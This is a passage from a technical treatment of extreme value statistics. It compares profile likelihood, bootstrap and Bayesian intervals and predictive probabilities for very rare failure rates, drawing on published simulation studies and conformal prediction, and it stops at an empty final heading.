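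The free-shape upper limit of 9 × 10^-6 is finite but not very informative, since it corresponds to 22,000 failures a day at 2.5 billion messages a day. A developer who sees no failures in 10,000 tests has an exact upper limit of 3.7 × 10^-4 from counting alone, so the free-shape extrapolation lowers the limit by a factor of about 40. With 1,000 tests and ten exceedances, it lowers the limit only about sixfold. The fixed-shape upper limit for 100 exceedances is 2 × 10^-8, more than 400 times lower than the free-shape limit of 9 × 10^-6.

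### Coverage in simulations

Belzile and Davison drew samples of 1,800 observations, fitted the model to the largest 20, 40 or 60, and estimated levels for a run of 9,000 observations. For the return level this means an extrapolation factor of 100 with 20 exceedances and 300 with 60. They also tested a modified profile, based on a technique called the tangent exponential model, which corrects the likelihood for small samples. For exponential data and nominal 95% intervals, the results were:

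| Exceedances | Method | True level above interval | True level below interval | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Delta, on the log of the level | 24% | 0% | 76% |
| 20 | Profile likelihood | 1% | 1.5% | 97.5% |
| 20 | Modified profile | 0% | 3.5% | 96.5% |
| 60 | Delta, on the log of the level | 19.5% | 0% | 80.5% |
| 60 | Profile likelihood | 5% | 1.5% | 93.5% |
| 60 | Modified profile | 2% | 3% | 95% |

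Belzile and Davison conclude that nobody should use delta intervals for these quantities, even after a transformation. The profile intervals have roughly the right coverage overall, but with 60 exceedances they fall entirely below the true value, which is the dangerous error, twice as often as they should. This happens because maximum likelihood tends to underestimate γ when there are few exceedances, which pulls the whole interval towards lower levels. The modified profile removes most of this bias, but its intervals were about 1.25 times as wide as the ordinary profile intervals with 60 exceedances and 1.75 to 2 times as wide with 20. Belzile and Davison recommend the modified profile for samples of more than about 50 exceedances.

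An earlier simulation study, *Profile Likelihood Intervals for Quantiles in Extreme Value Distributions* (Bolívar, Díaz-Francés and colleagues, 2010), also found that delta-method intervals covered the true value less often than profile intervals. It used block maxima, such as the wettest day of each year, and the corresponding three-parameter model, with 10,000 simulated samples for each setting, to estimate the 95% and 99% quantiles. When the true shape was zero, profile intervals for the 99% quantile covered it in 94.4% of samples of 25 maxima and 94.8% of samples of 100. The symmetric delta-method intervals covered it in 82% and 91%.

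These tests show that the 1.92 rule works well for lopsided likelihoods at moderate distances when the data come from the fitted model or something near it, but they cannot establish that a free-shape interval has 95% coverage at a distance of ten million.

### What a simpler model saves

At γ = 0, fixing the shape makes the large-sample interval for a return level 1.6 times narrower at d = 100 and 7 times narrower at d = 10^7.

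The shorter interval is reliable only if the analyst has a reason for the assumption that does not come from the same data. Bolívar and colleagues instead used the sign of each sample's estimated shape to choose between a heavy-tailed submodel and one with an upper limit, then computed the profile interval within that submodel. The intervals were usually shorter than those from the full model, especially when the true shape was close to zero. But with a true shape of 0.1, coverage for the 99% quantile fell to 89% in samples of 100 and 86% in samples of 25, while the full model's coverage stayed above 94%. Most of the failures came from samples in which the estimated shape was negative by chance, so the fitted tail had an upper limit that the true distribution lacked, and the whole interval was too low.

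Bolívar and colleagues describe this automatic choice as a worst case, since an expert would use outside knowledge. A formal test of γ = 0 offers little protection, though. When the true shape γ was 0.1, its profile interval still contained zero in 79% of samples of size 50 and 68% of samples of size 100. Yet an event with a one-in-a-billion probability under γ = 0 is 680 times as likely under γ = 0.1.

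### Numerical trouble and irregular likelihoods

The upper limit of a return level can be hard to compute for a heavy tail. The level grows roughly like d^γ far from the threshold, so at d = 10,000 an increase of 0.1 in γ multiplies it by about 2.5. A small loss of likelihood therefore allows a large increase in the level, and the profile becomes almost flat on the right. A root-finding program may then fail to find where the curve crosses the cut-off.

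Tails with a low upper limit cause a different problem. The 1.92 rule relies on the log-likelihood becoming parabolic as data accumulate, which happens for the generalized Pareto model only if γ is above −1/2. Below that value, the density drops so abruptly at the upper limit that the largest observation locates the limit more precisely than the usual theory predicts. Belzile, Dutang and colleagues (2022) warn in *A modeler's guide to extreme value software* that most programs still print misleading standard errors when γ lies between −1 and −1/2.

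When the shape γ is below −1, the density becomes infinite at the upper limit. The likelihood then has no maximum, because it grows without bound as the limit approaches the largest observation. Belzile and colleagues advise restricting the fit to γ ≥ −1 and checking whether the solution lies on that boundary. Not all software does this. In their 1,000 simulated samples, which averaged 20 exceedances each, some packages returned shapes below −1, and two returned a shape of exactly zero suspiciously often.

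Bolívar and colleagues suggest replacing the densities in the likelihood with probabilities, using the fact that real measurements are rounded. An observation recorded as 5.3 lies between 5.25 and 5.35, and the probability of that range is finite even where the density is not, so the likelihood no longer becomes infinite. In their simulations, the density-based likelihood caused numerical problems in about 5% of samples of 25 observations when the shape was −0.5, and in none of the samples of 100.

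Belzile and Davison note that shape estimates below −0.3 are rare in applications, so they expect irregularity to matter only rarely. Very small samples are the exception. With ten exceedances and a true shape of zero, an estimate of −1/2 is less than two standard errors away.

### The upper limit as a safety margin

A recent use of profile likelihood is in conformal prediction, a way of attaching reliable intervals to the output of any prediction model. The analyst runs the model on a separate calibration set and scores each case by how far the outcome exceeded the prediction. A high quantile of these scores becomes the safety margin for new predictions. If the calibration and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, a new outcome stays within the margin with at least the chosen probability 1 − α.

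Conformal prediction can guarantee coverage of 1 − α with a finite margin only if α is at least 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of calibration cases. For smaller α, the required quantile lies beyond the largest score, and the method returns an infinite margin. In *Extreme Conformal Prediction*, Pasche, Lam and Engelke (2025) instead fit a generalized Pareto model to the largest scores. They use the upper end of a confidence interval, with error rate α₂, for the quantile that a score exceeds with probability α₁, because the estimated quantile itself would often be too low. If the interval has correct coverage, a new score stays below its upper end with probability at least (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂). Setting both rates to α/2 makes this at least 1 − α.

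Pasche and colleagues prefer the profile limit because it reflects the asymmetry of the uncertainty and is usually the highest of the limits they compared. In simulations with 1,000 to 10,000 calibration scores and α from 10^-3 to 10^-5, the profile limit reached the target coverage on average in every heavy-tailed scenario that started from perfect quantile predictions. The delta limit and the bootstrap limit, which comes from refitting the model to resampled data, fell slightly short at the smallest α. When a neural network supplied the predictions, the profile limit also fell slightly short in one scenario, with α = 10^-5 and the largest calibration set.

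These results are compatible with Belzile and Davison's finding that upper profile limits are too low too often. Pasche and colleagues check how often new observations exceed the limit on average, and they use a confidence level far above 95%, which leaves room for some error. The high confidence level also makes the margins wider than necessary at moderate levels and for lighter tails.

In the smallest samples, with 1,000 scores, 50 exceedances and α = 10^-5, the flat profile prevented the program from finding the upper limit in up to 85% of runs. The failure rate fell to at most 2% with 3,163 scores and to zero with 10,000. Changing the threshold slightly or dividing α differently often solved the problem. If that fails, Pasche and colleagues use the bootstrap limit, which always exists.

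They applied this combined procedure to daily forecasts of the river Aare in Bern, with ten years of data for calibration and 38 for testing. At the highest level, 99.99%, they expected 1.4 exceedances in the test period. The ordinary conformal margin was infinite at that level, while the extrapolated margins were finite and met the target for every prediction model tried.

The extrapolated method lacks the finite-sample guarantee of ordinary conformal prediction. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* describes its coverage as asymptotic and subject to assumptions, and Pasche and colleagues point out that no method can bound quantiles beyond the data without assumptions about the distribution. The longest extrapolation in their simulations has d = 10,000. For α = 10^-9, the same method would need a confidence interval with an error rate of 5 × 10^-10, which raises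 the permitted drop in log-likelihood from 1.92 to about 19. With 100 exceedances, this interval is as wide as a 95% interval from ten exceedances, and it relies on the chi-squared approximation far into the distribution's tail.

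## Bootstrap intervals

The bootstrap estimates the uncertainty of a fitted tail by repeating the fit on many artificial samples and measuring how much the estimates vary. It doesn't require a formula for the standard error or a search along a likelihood curve.

### Resampling and simulating

The nonparametric bootstrap takes its artificial samples from the data:

1. Draw n values at random from the n observations, with replacement, so that some observations appear several times and others not at all.
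2. Take the (k+1)-th largest of these values as the new threshold, fit the generalized Pareto model to the k values above it, and compute a new estimate p̂* of the exceedance probability of x.
3. Repeat the first two steps about a thousand times.

In the parametric bootstrap, the analyst instead simulates k exceedances from the fitted generalized Pareto distribution, which has shape γ̂ and scale â. The analyst then refits the model to them and computes p̂*.

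Each refit should repeat every choice the original analysis based on the data. For example, *Dimension Reduction in Multivariate Extremes via Latent Linear Factor Models* (2026) reselects the model's tuning parameter in each of the 999 resamples it uses to find intervals for small joint tail probabilities. De Haan and Zhou (2021), in *Bootstrapping Extreme Value Estimators*, resample the whole data set because they expect resampling only the k exceedances, which would take less work, to introduce too little randomness.

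Varga and colleagues describe the parametric bootstrap as more common than the nonparametric one for extremes. It has an advantage in very small samples, because a nonparametric refit to ten exceedances uses only about six distinct values on average. However, the parametric version relies more heavily on the fitted model, which generates all of its artificial data.

### Three kinds of interval

The percentile interval runs from the 2.5% quantile of the refitted estimates to the 97.5% quantile.

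The basic interval uses the difference between p̂* and p̂ to approximate the difference between p̂ and the true p. It runs from 2p̂ − q(97.5%) to 2p̂ − q(2.5%), where q denotes a quantile of the refitted estimates. On the logarithmic scale, the limits become p̂²/q(97.5%) and p̂²/q(2.5%).

To compute a studentized interval, the analyst divides the error of each refit by that refit's standard error, multiplies the quantiles of these ratios by the original standard error, and subtracts the results from the original estimate. Studentizing helps when the standard error depends on the value of the estimate.

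For a fixed-shape fit to an exponential tail, the limits of a parametric bootstrap follow from the exact distribution of the estimated scale. With ten exceedances, d = 10^7 and an estimate of 10^-9, they are:

| Interval | Lower limit | Upper limit | Coverage | True value above interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile | 3 × 10^-17 | 8 × 10^-7 | 92.3% | 7.4% |
| Basic, on ln p | 1 × 10^-12 | 0.04 | 89.7% | 0% |
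| Studentized, on the scale, converted to p | 1 × 10^-14 | 4 × 10^-6 | 95.0% | 2.5% |

The basic interval's upper limit of 0.04 is impossible, because x lies above a threshold that only 1% of observations exceed. The percentile interval falls below the true probability too often, because a sample that underestimates the scale produces refitted scales that are also too low and vary too little. With 100 exceedances, the percentile interval's coverage improves to 94.7%. These coverage figures don't depend on the extrapolation distance, because the scale is the only unknown.

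### Why resampling fails for the maximum

Statisticians had reason to doubt that resampling would work for extremes. A resample of size n misses the largest observation with probability (1 − 1/n)^n, which is close to 1/e, or 37%. The other 63% of resamples contain it, so their maximum equals the observed maximum, and no resample can have a larger one. The maximum of a fresh sample from a continuous distribution would almost never equal the observed maximum, and would exceed it half the time. The resampled maxima therefore have the wrong distribution, and a larger n doesn't correct this.

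Smaller resamples avoid the problem because most of them miss the largest observation when their size m is a small fraction of n. Geluk and de Haan (2002) argued in *On bootstrap sample size in extreme value theory* that estimating an intermediate quantile, such as the threshold of a tail fit, also requires smaller resamples. But Litvinova and Silvapulle note that such methods do not seem to perform well in finite samples, and prove that full-size resamples work for the threshold.

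In a sample of n observations, the number above the population's 1 − k/n quantile has a binomial distribution with mean k and standard deviation about √k. The number of resampled values above the observed threshold has the same distribution. For k = 100, both counts typically vary by about ten, so resampling moves the threshold by about as much as drawing new data would. The shape and scale estimates also use all k exceedances, so the largest one matters less as k grows. With only ten exceedances, the largest still matters a lot, and it is missing from 37% of resamples and appears at least twice in 26%.

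### The validity theorem

Litvinova and Silvapulle prove that the full-sample bootstrap gives valid intervals for high quantiles and tail probabilities as the sample grows. For a tail probability, they compare two standardized errors:

√k (p̂*/p̂ − 1) / w(d̂*) and √k (p̂/p − 1) / w(d̂)

Here w is the multiplier that describes how errors grow with distance, and d̂ and d̂* are the extrapolation factors calculated from p̂ and p̂*. The analyst can observe the first error but not the second. The theorem shows that the distribution of the first, given the data, converges to the distribution of the second. It requires independent observations from a sufficiently smooth distribution, and these further conditions:

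- The number of exceedances k grows without limit, while k/n shrinks to zero.
- The bias from the tail's departure from the generalized Pareto form becomes negligible compared with the random error of order 1/√k. If γ is zero or positive, the departure must also shrink at least as fast as some power of k/n.
- The shape γ is above −1/2.
- The extrapolation factor d grows, but w(d)/√k shrinks to zero.

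The theorem for a high quantile holds for any γ and, instead of the last condition, requires that np/k and ln(np)/√k both tend to zero.

The theorem therefore removes the general objection to resampling but does not extend the range of reliable extrapolation. The standard case, with a free shape parameter, violates the condition on w(d), so the theorem cannot be used to assess the bootstrap's accuracy there.

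### Simulations close to the data

Litvinova and Silvapulle tested the method on nine distributions. Five had heavy tails (Student's t with 2, 4 and 8 degrees of freedom, and two Fréchet distributions), two had light tails (exponential and normal) and two had upper limits (both beta distributions). They drew samples of 200 and 1,000 observations and resampled each one 1,000 times.

With n = 200, the target probabilities were 5/n, 1/n and 1/(2n). With n = 1,000, they were 1/n, 1/(2n) and 1/(4n). The rarest target event therefore had a probability of 0.00025 and would occur on average once in every four samples of 1,000.

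Litvinova and Silvapulle plot the coverage against k and describe it as reasonably close to 95%, compared with other published simulations. The percentile interval did better than the other two kinds. It also covered the true probability more often than the symmetric large-sample interval for every distribution except the two Fréchet ones, where coverage was similar. Its advantage was generally greatest for lighter tails, and the two methods gave intervals of similar length.

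The results are encouraging partly because the theorem for tail probabilities does not cover two of the nine distributions. The normal tail approaches its exponential limit too slowly, and one of the beta distributions has γ = −1/2 exactly.

For the Danish fire losses, Litvinova and Silvapulle computed intervals for the probability of a loss above 300 million kroner, using between 20 and 300 exceedances. The probability estimates were stable between about 45 and 105 exceedances. The bootstrap and large-sample intervals were similar, but the bootstrap intervals varied slightly less with the number of exceedances and were slightly longer on average.

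All of this evidence comes from short extrapolations. With 100 exceedances from a sample of 1,000, even the rarest simulated target has d = 400.

### Refits that give a probability of zero

A refit gives a probability of exactly zero whenever its fitted upper limit is below x. This rarely happens when x is close to the data, but it becomes common as x moves further out.

Suppose a free-shape fit to 100 exceedances gives γ̂ = 0 and p̂ = 10^-9. Under the large-sample normal approximation for the refitted shape and scale, about 25% of bootstrap refits give a tail probability of zero. At d = 400 the share is 2.5%, which would barely affect a 95% interval. With ten exceedances and d = 10^7, the share is roughly 40%.

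With 100 exceedances, the percentile interval then runs from zero to about 3 × 10^-6. The profile likelihood interval also starts at zero, but its upper limit is about three times as high for a typical sample of this size.

The other two intervals fail because some refits give an estimate of zero. The basic interval on p has an upper limit of 2p̂ − 0, or 2 × 10^-9, which is far too low. On ln p, its upper limit is infinite, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. A studentized interval needs a standard error for every refit, and the usual formula has no meaning when the estimate is zero. Discarding the zeros would give a positive lower limit that the data don't support.

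### Errors that every refit inherits

The refits vary around the fitted shape γ̂, whereas the analyst wants to know about the true shape γ. de Haan and Zhou separate the errors for a moment-based estimator. In simplified form,

γ̂ = γ + sampling error + bias

γ̂* = γ̂ + resampling error

The bias in γ̂ comes from the tail's departure from the generalized Pareto form. The bootstrap can estimate the variance of γ̂ because the resampling error has about the same spread as the sampling error. But each refitted estimate γ̂* has the same bias as γ̂, so the bias cancels when the analyst compares the two, and the bootstrap cannot detect it however many resamples the analyst draws.

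The refits are also based on the original estimate, including its sampling error, which makes the interval unstable at long distances. Suppose the true tail is exponential, with 100 exceedances and d = 10^7. The upper limit of the percentile interval is about 10^-7 if γ̂ is one standard error too low, at −0.1, and about 1.5 × 10^-5 if it is one standard error too high, at 0.1. Two ordinary samples from the same tail can therefore give upper limits that differ by a factor of more than 100.

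A low γ̂ also makes the refits less variable, since the standard error is about (1 + γ̂)/√k. By the same approximation, the whole percentile interval lies below the true probability in about 5% of samples, twice the nominal rate. Maximum likelihood also tends to underestimate γ in small samples, and the refits underestimate it a second time, so the interval is too low even more often.

### Block maxima

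For a model fitted to block maxima, such as each year's highest daily rainfall, the right way to resample depends on how the analyst forms the blocks.

*Bootstrapping Estimators based on the Block Maxima Method* (Bücher and Staud, 2025) proves that resampling the maxima of non-overlapping blocks is valid. Resampling the daily observations and building new blocks from them is not valid. The original estimate depends partly on which large observations shared a block, and the new blocks shuffle them, so the refits center on the wrong value. De Haan and Zhou show that the variance of the refits is still usable. In one simulated example with 10,000 observations, a statistical test found a clear difference between the bootstrap errors and the true estimation errors for the rebuilt blocks, but no difference for a threshold fit.

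Overlapping blocks usually reduce the variance of the estimates slightly. Instead of one maximum per calendar year, the analyst takes the maximum of every 365-day window, starting a new window each day. Bücher and Staud prove that bootstrapping these maxima by cutting the series of maxima into segments and resampling the segments gives too small a variance, even for independent observations. Windows near the end of one segment share observations with windows in the next, and resampling the segments separately loses that dependence.

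Bücher and Staud fix this by dividing the daily data into segments of two or three years and joining the end of each segment to its beginning to form a circle. The analyst takes the maximum of every one-year window around each circle, then resamples whole circles. No window crosses from one circle to another, and every observation appears in the same number of windows. Bücher and Staud prove that this method reproduces the error distribution of the overlapping-block estimator.

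Even valid resampling can give intervals that are too short. Bücher and Staud simulated 50 to 100 years of data and used basic intervals for the 100-year return level. Coverage was below 95% in most settings, especially with fewer years. To correct this, they multiply the distance from the estimate to each limit by

c = 2.48 − 0.01m + 0.68γ

where m is the number of years. At γ = 0, the factor is about 2.0 for 50 years and 1.5 for 100 years. The shortfall is probably due in part to the basic interval, which puts the longer side below the estimate when the refitted levels have a long upper tail.

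The corrected intervals had close to 95% coverage, including in separate simulations of rainfall, temperature and stock returns. Bücher and Staud warn that different factors may be needed for other targets, for records shorter than 40 years or longer than 100, and for shape parameters outside −0.2 to 0.2. The correction was substantial even though the samples would contain an average of 0.5 to 1 exceedances of the 100-year level.

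### Comparison with profile likelihood

In the conformal prediction simulations by Pasche and colleagues, the percentile bootstrap limit covered new observations slightly less often than required at the most extreme levels. At moderate levels, it exceeded the required coverage by less than the profile limit did. With normally distributed noise, both limits covered new observations more often than required.

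Varga and colleagues cite earlier reports that bootstrap intervals for extremes are too short, and they combine the bootstrap with profile likelihood. They multiply each observation's log-likelihood by a random weight with mean 1, then compute a profile interval from the weighted likelihood. The weights add variability, so the permitted drop in the log-likelihood doubles from 1.92 to 3.84. For Hungarian rainfall, the resulting intervals were usually wider than ordinary profile intervals.

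## Bayesian intervals and predictive probabilities

The bootstrap measures how much an estimate would vary from sample to sample. A Bayesian analysis instead produces a probability distribution for the unknown scale and shape of the tail. It starts from a prior, which describes how plausible each pair of values is before the analyst sees the data, and multiplies it by the same generalized Pareto likelihood that the profile method uses:

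posterior(a, γ) ∝ prior(a, γ) × likelihood(a, γ)

The posterior has no simple formula when the shape is free, so analysts simulate thousands of pairs (a, γ) from it. Each pair implies one return level and one exceedance probability. The 95% credible interval for each quantity runs from the 2.5% to the 97.5% quantile of its simulated values. A pair whose upper limit lies below x gives a probability of zero, so when x is far beyond the data, the interval for p can start at zero, as the profile likelihood interval does.

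Dombry, Padoan and Rizzelli (2025), in *Asymptotic theory for Bayesian inference and prediction*, apply this method to daily losses on the S&P 500 index from 1988 to 2007. Using the largest 210 of 5,043 observations, they find a 95% credible interval for γ from 0.16 to 0.36, which is strong evidence of a heavy tail.

The calculation is simple when γ is fixed at zero and the prior is proportional to 1/a, which makes every order of magnitude of the scale a equally plausible. The sum of the exceedance amounts divided by a then has a gamma distribution with shape k. The credible interval for p has the same limits as the studentized bootstrap interval, so its coverage is exactly 95%. When γ is also estimated, coverage depends on the prior.

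### Priors for the shape

Most analysts keep 1/a for the scale and choose a separate prior for γ. The prior 1/a is improper, meaning that its total over all values is infinite. This is acceptable as long as the posterior has a finite total, which makes it a proper distribution. Four common choices for γ are:

| Prior | Density for γ, up to a constant | Exceedances sufficient for a proper posterior | Density at γ = 1 relative to γ = 0 |
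|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Maximal data information | exp(−γ), for γ ≥ −1 | 1 | 0.37 |
| Jeffreys | 1/((1 + γ)√(1 + 2γ)), for γ > −1/2 | 1 | 0.29 |
| Cauchy, width 0.154 | 1/(1 + γ²/0.154²), for γ ≥ −1 | 3 | 0.02 |

*Cross-validatory extreme value threshold selection and uncertainty* (Northrop, Attalides and Jonathan, 2016) compares these priors for forecasting ocean storms. The first three follow from general rules and use no knowledge of the sea. The Jeffreys prior is the square root of the determinant of the Fisher information, so it doesn't depend on how the analyst parametrizes the model. The maximal data information prior is the exponential of the average log density, and it favors parameter values under which each observation is more informative.

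For this model, the maximal data information prior grows without bound as γ falls, so the posterior is proper only if the analyst sets a lower bound for γ. Northrop and colleagues use −1, the same bound that maximum likelihood fits need. The Jeffreys prior is infinite at γ = −1/2, which can give the posterior a second peak there, unrelated to the data, when there are few exceedances.

An informative prior uses knowledge from outside the sample. For example, hydrologists studying river flows and rainfall have used a beta prior that confines γ to between −1/2 and 1/2. The Cauchy prior in the table is only weakly informative. Northrop and colleagues chose its width after asking oceanographers how high waves in the Gulf of Mexico could plausibly be.

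### When credible intervals have the right coverage

Dombry and colleagues prove that, for independent observations, the coverage of 95% credible intervals for γ approaches 95% as the number of exceedances k grows. The prior for γ must be positive and continuous at the true value, bounded for positive γ, and have a finite integral between −1/2 and 0. The flat, Jeffreys and maximal data information priors all qualify when restricted to γ > −1/2. The proof shows that the posterior approaches a normal distribution with the center and spread given by maximum likelihood theory, so the influence of the prior fades.

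The theorem extends to return levels under two further restrictions. First, ln d must become small compared with √k, a condition that also limits maximum likelihood intervals. The standard case is far from meeting it, since making ln d even a tenth of √k would take about 26,000 exceedances. Second, the tail must approach the generalized Pareto form fast enough for the bias to be negligible. As in the bootstrap theorem, this excludes normal data.

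In simulations, Dombry and colleagues found coverage close to 95% even with 20 exceedances from a sample of 155. They used nine distributions, covering all three kinds of tail, and estimated the level that one observation in 1,000 exceeds, extrapolating by a factor of about 50 to 130. Intervals from the posterior quantiles did better than symmetric intervals around the posterior mean.

Dependence between observations makes the ordinary posterior too narrow, even in large samples. The likelihood multiplies the densities as if the exceedances were independent, although a cluster of large values may come from a single event. Carl and colleagues correct for this by stretching the posterior around the maximum likelihood estimate until its spread matches an estimate of the true sampling variance. They then rescale the posterior of the return level to include uncertainty about the threshold, which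 the basic method ignores.

They prove that the adjusted intervals reach nominal coverage in time series, again only if ln d is small compared with √k. In one simulated series, each value was 0.8 times the previous value plus heavy-tailed noise. With 4,000 observations and 400 exceedances, the ordinary 95% credible interval for the one-in-4,000 level covered it in 45% of samples. The adjusted interval covered it in 92%, and a symmetric interval from maximum likelihood covered it in 72%. When the exceedances were independent, the ordinary posterior had slightly better coverage than the adjusted one.

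*Asymptotic theory for the likelihood-based block maxima method in time series* (Carl, Padoan and Rizzelli, 2025) proves similar results for models fitted to block maxima. In this setting, the ordinary posterior fails for the extremal index, which is roughly one divided by the average size of a cluster of extremes, and the paper proposes an adjusted posterior for it.

### The chance that the next query fails

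A credible interval describes uncertainty about p. A developer may also want the predictive probability, which is the probability that the next query exceeds x, given everything known so far. It is the average of p over the posterior.

In the fixed-shape case, an exceedance passes the threshold by more than y with probability exp(−y/a). Averaging this over the posterior, with the prior 1/a, gives

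predictive chance of passing y = (1 + y/(kȳ))^(−k)

Here ȳ is the average of the k observed exceedance amounts. The usual estimate, exp(−y/ȳ), is known as the plug-in estimate because it treats the fitted scale as the true one. In the standard case the level is 16.1 times ȳ above the threshold. Multiplying by the 1% of observations that pass the threshold gives:

| Exceedances | Plug-in probability | 95% credible interval | Predictive probability | Expected failures per day |
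|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10^-9 | 1 × 10^-14 to 4 × 10^-6 | 6.8 × 10^-7 | 1,700 |
| 100 | 10^-9 | 4 × 10^-11 to 2 × 10^-8 | 3.2 × 10^-9 | 8 |

The last column assumes 2.5 billion messages a day, at which the plug-in estimate gives 2.5 failures a day. The predictive probability is about 680 times the plug-in value with ten exceedances and about three times with a hundred.

The increase occurs because p can be thousands of times higher than 10^-9 if the true scale is larger than the estimate, but can fall by at most 10^-9 if the scale is smaller. With ten exceedances, the 5% of the posterior with the largest p contributes about 90% of the predictive probability. The posterior median is only 1.7 × 10^-9.

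The predictive formula is a generalized Pareto tail with shape 1/k and scale ȳ. An analyst who is certain that the tail is exponential, but has only ten exceedances to estimate its scale, should therefore forecast as if γ were 0.1. The correction shrinks as k grows. For large k, the ratio of the predictive to the plug-in value is about exp((ln d)²/(2k)), so at d = 10^7 the two differ by less than 10% only when there are more than about 1,350 exceedances.

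### With a free shape, heavy tails dominate the average

The average becomes much more sensitive to the prior when γ is unknown. At 16.1 scale units above the threshold, the exceedance probability is 10^-9 if γ = 0, 1.2 × 10^-4 if γ = 0.5, and 5.8 × 10^-4 if γ = 1. A posterior probability of one in 600,000 on γ = 1 would double a predictive probability of 10^-9.

Ten exceedances are too few to rule out a heavy tail with confidence. For typical exponential data, the best-fitting tail with γ = 1 still has 23% of the likelihood of the exponential tail, so the data reduce its weight relative to the exponential by a factor of only about four. Any further reduction must come from the prior. With a hundred exceedances, the relative likelihood falls to about 5 × 10^-7 for γ = 1 but is still about 7% for γ = 0.3.

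The resulting predictive probabilities, calculated roughly from the average log-likelihood for exponential data and with γ restricted to values above −1/2, are:

| Prior for γ | 10 exceedances | 100 exceedances |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at zero | 7 × 10^-7 | 3 × 10^-9 |
| Cauchy, width 0.154 | 2 × 10^-5 | 6 × 10^-7 |
| Maximal data information | 8 × 10^-5 | 1 × 10^-6 |
| Flat | 3 × 10^-4 | 2 × 10^-6 |

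With ten exceedances, changing the prior changes the predictive probability more than tenfold when the shape parameter γ is estimated rather than fixed. Under the flat prior, tails with γ above 1 have about 20% of the posterior weight but contribute about 80% of the predictive probability. These tails have an infinite mean, and few developers would consider them realistic for a score. The result is also barely better than counting failures. For zero failures in 1,000 tests, the Jeffreys prior for a proportion gives a predictive probability of 5 × 10^-4 without any extrapolation.

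With a hundred exceedances, the priors that leave the shape free give predictive probabilities within a factor of about three of each other. Fixing the shape at zero, which is itself a prior that gives no weight to heavy tails, still lowers the predictive probability by a factor of 200 or more.

Northrop and colleagues ran into this problem with data on 315 storms in the Gulf of Mexico between 1900 and 2005. The data gave each storm's peak significant wave height, which is four times the standard deviation of the sea surface elevation. Using the highest quarter of the storms, they predicted that the largest significant wave height would have a median of 31.6 m over 1,000 years and 56.7 m over 10,000 years. The highest ever measured in any ocean is 20.63 m, and the oceanographers' own figures imply about 22.5 m for 10,000 years.

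The top 16 storms were too few to rule out large values of γ. The posterior probability was about 20% that γ exceeded 1/2 and 5% that it exceeded 1. The Cauchy prior removed the most unrealistic forecasts. It had little effect when the analysis used the top 35% of storms, because the data outweighed it. With the top 16, the posterior for γ was only slightly narrower than the prior, so the forecast depended mostly on the oceanographers' judgment.

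One way to avoid the problem is to assume that γ is negative, since waves must have some upper limit. Northrop and colleagues warn that this may make forecasts too low over the periods that matter to engineers.

Dombry and colleagues prove that the predictive distribution of an exceedance approaches the true one as k grows, but only for priors that exclude very heavy tails (γ of 1 or more). They measure closeness by the average distance between matching quantiles of the two distributions. That average gives very little weight to the one-in-ten-million exceedance, which is the target in the standard case, so the forecast there could be badly wrong even when the distance is small.

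### A test of plug-in and predictive forecasts

Northrop and colleagues tested both kinds of forecast in a simulation where they knew the true tail. Each simulated data set covered 50 years with ten observations a year. Either 10% or 50% of observations exceeded the threshold, and the true shape parameter was 0.1 or −0.2. They forecast the largest value over the next 100, 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 years.

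They repeated the following steps 10,000 times:

1. Simulate 50 years of data and fit the tail.
2. Simulate the largest value over the future period from the true tail.
3. Record the probability that the forecast had given to a maximum no larger than this value.

If the forecasts are right, the recorded probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with about 10% in each tenth of the range. Chance alone would move each share by about 0.6 percentage points.

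Too many outcomes fell in the lowest and highest tenths of the plug-in forecasts. These forecasts were too narrow because they ignored the uncertainty in the fitted parameters, so very large maxima occurred more often than forecast. With the predictive forecasts, outcomes were spread much more evenly across the tenths for every prior tested. The remaining errors varied with the weight each prior gave to heavy tails. The flat prior predicted large values too often, the maximal data information prior predicted them too rarely, and the Jeffreys prior predicted them even more rarely.

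Northrop and colleagues therefore tried priors between the flat and maximal data information versions, and settled on one proportional to exp(−0.6γ). They call it a reasonable compromise and do not claim that it is optimal. They chose it using the same simulated cases in which it then did well.

The longest period contains a million observations, an extrapolation factor of 100,000 or 500,000. This is much closer to the standard case than most published tests. Good calibration is therefore possible when extrapolating this far from 50 to 250 exceedances, as long as the tail follows the generalized Pareto model exactly, as it did in this simulation. The forecasts were still wide. A forecast is calibrated if its stated uncertainty is right on average, which can be true even of a very vague forecast.

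### Calibrating priors

A forecaster is calibrated if events assigned probability α happen in a fraction α of cases. A prior whose predictive probabilities are calibrated is called a calibrating prior.

When the shape is fixed, the prior 1/a gives exactly calibrated predictions. Whatever the true scale, the ratio of a new exceedance amount to the average of k earlier ones exceeds c with probability (1 + c/k)^(−k). The predictive formula gives the same probability, so its forecasts are right over repeated samples. The plug-in estimate is not calibrated. If many analysts each used it with ten exceedances to estimate the level that has a one-in-a-billion probability of being exceeded, new observations would exceed those levels 680 times as often as the analysts expected. To be right on average, they would have to place the level 40 average exceedance amounts above the threshold instead of 16.

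Sweeting and Jewson (2026), in *The predictive discrepancy*, show how to look for such priors in models where exact calibration is impossible. They calculate how far the coverage of predictive intervals departs from the stated probability, to first order in one over the sample size. The predictive discrepancy is the root mean square, over all probability levels, of the rate at which this error changes with the level. That rate is roughly the relative error in the coverage of a narrow band of levels. They then find the prior that minimizes the discrepancy at each parameter value. This prior often depends on the data, because the maximum likelihood estimate determines how steeply the prior rises or falls near that estimate.

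For the generalized Pareto model, the prior 1/(a|γ|) gives an improper posterior for any sample, even though it combines priors that work when only one parameter is unknown. The likelihood is almost constant near γ = 0, and 1/|γ| has an infinite integral there. Sweeting and Jewson find a workable alternative for positive γ, which in terms of a and γ is proportional to 1/(a(1 + γ)). It puts nearly the same weight on heavy tails as the prior that Northrop and colleagues found by a quite different method, simulation. At γ = 1, the density of Sweeting and Jewson's prior is 50% of its value at γ = 0, compared with 55% for the prior found by simulation.

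The agreement does not extend to one-in-a-billion events. Sweeting and Jewson bound the absolute error of the best prior's predictive probability at less than about 1/k, to first order. With a hundred exceedances the bound is 0.01, but the target probability among exceedances is one in ten million. They report that calibration worsens at very small probabilities, and that the relative error normally grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. An analyst can choose a prior that gives small probabilities more weight, but loses some accuracy elsewhere. Their theory also does not cover negative γ, because the range of possible values then depends on the unknown parameters.

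### What one probability leaves out

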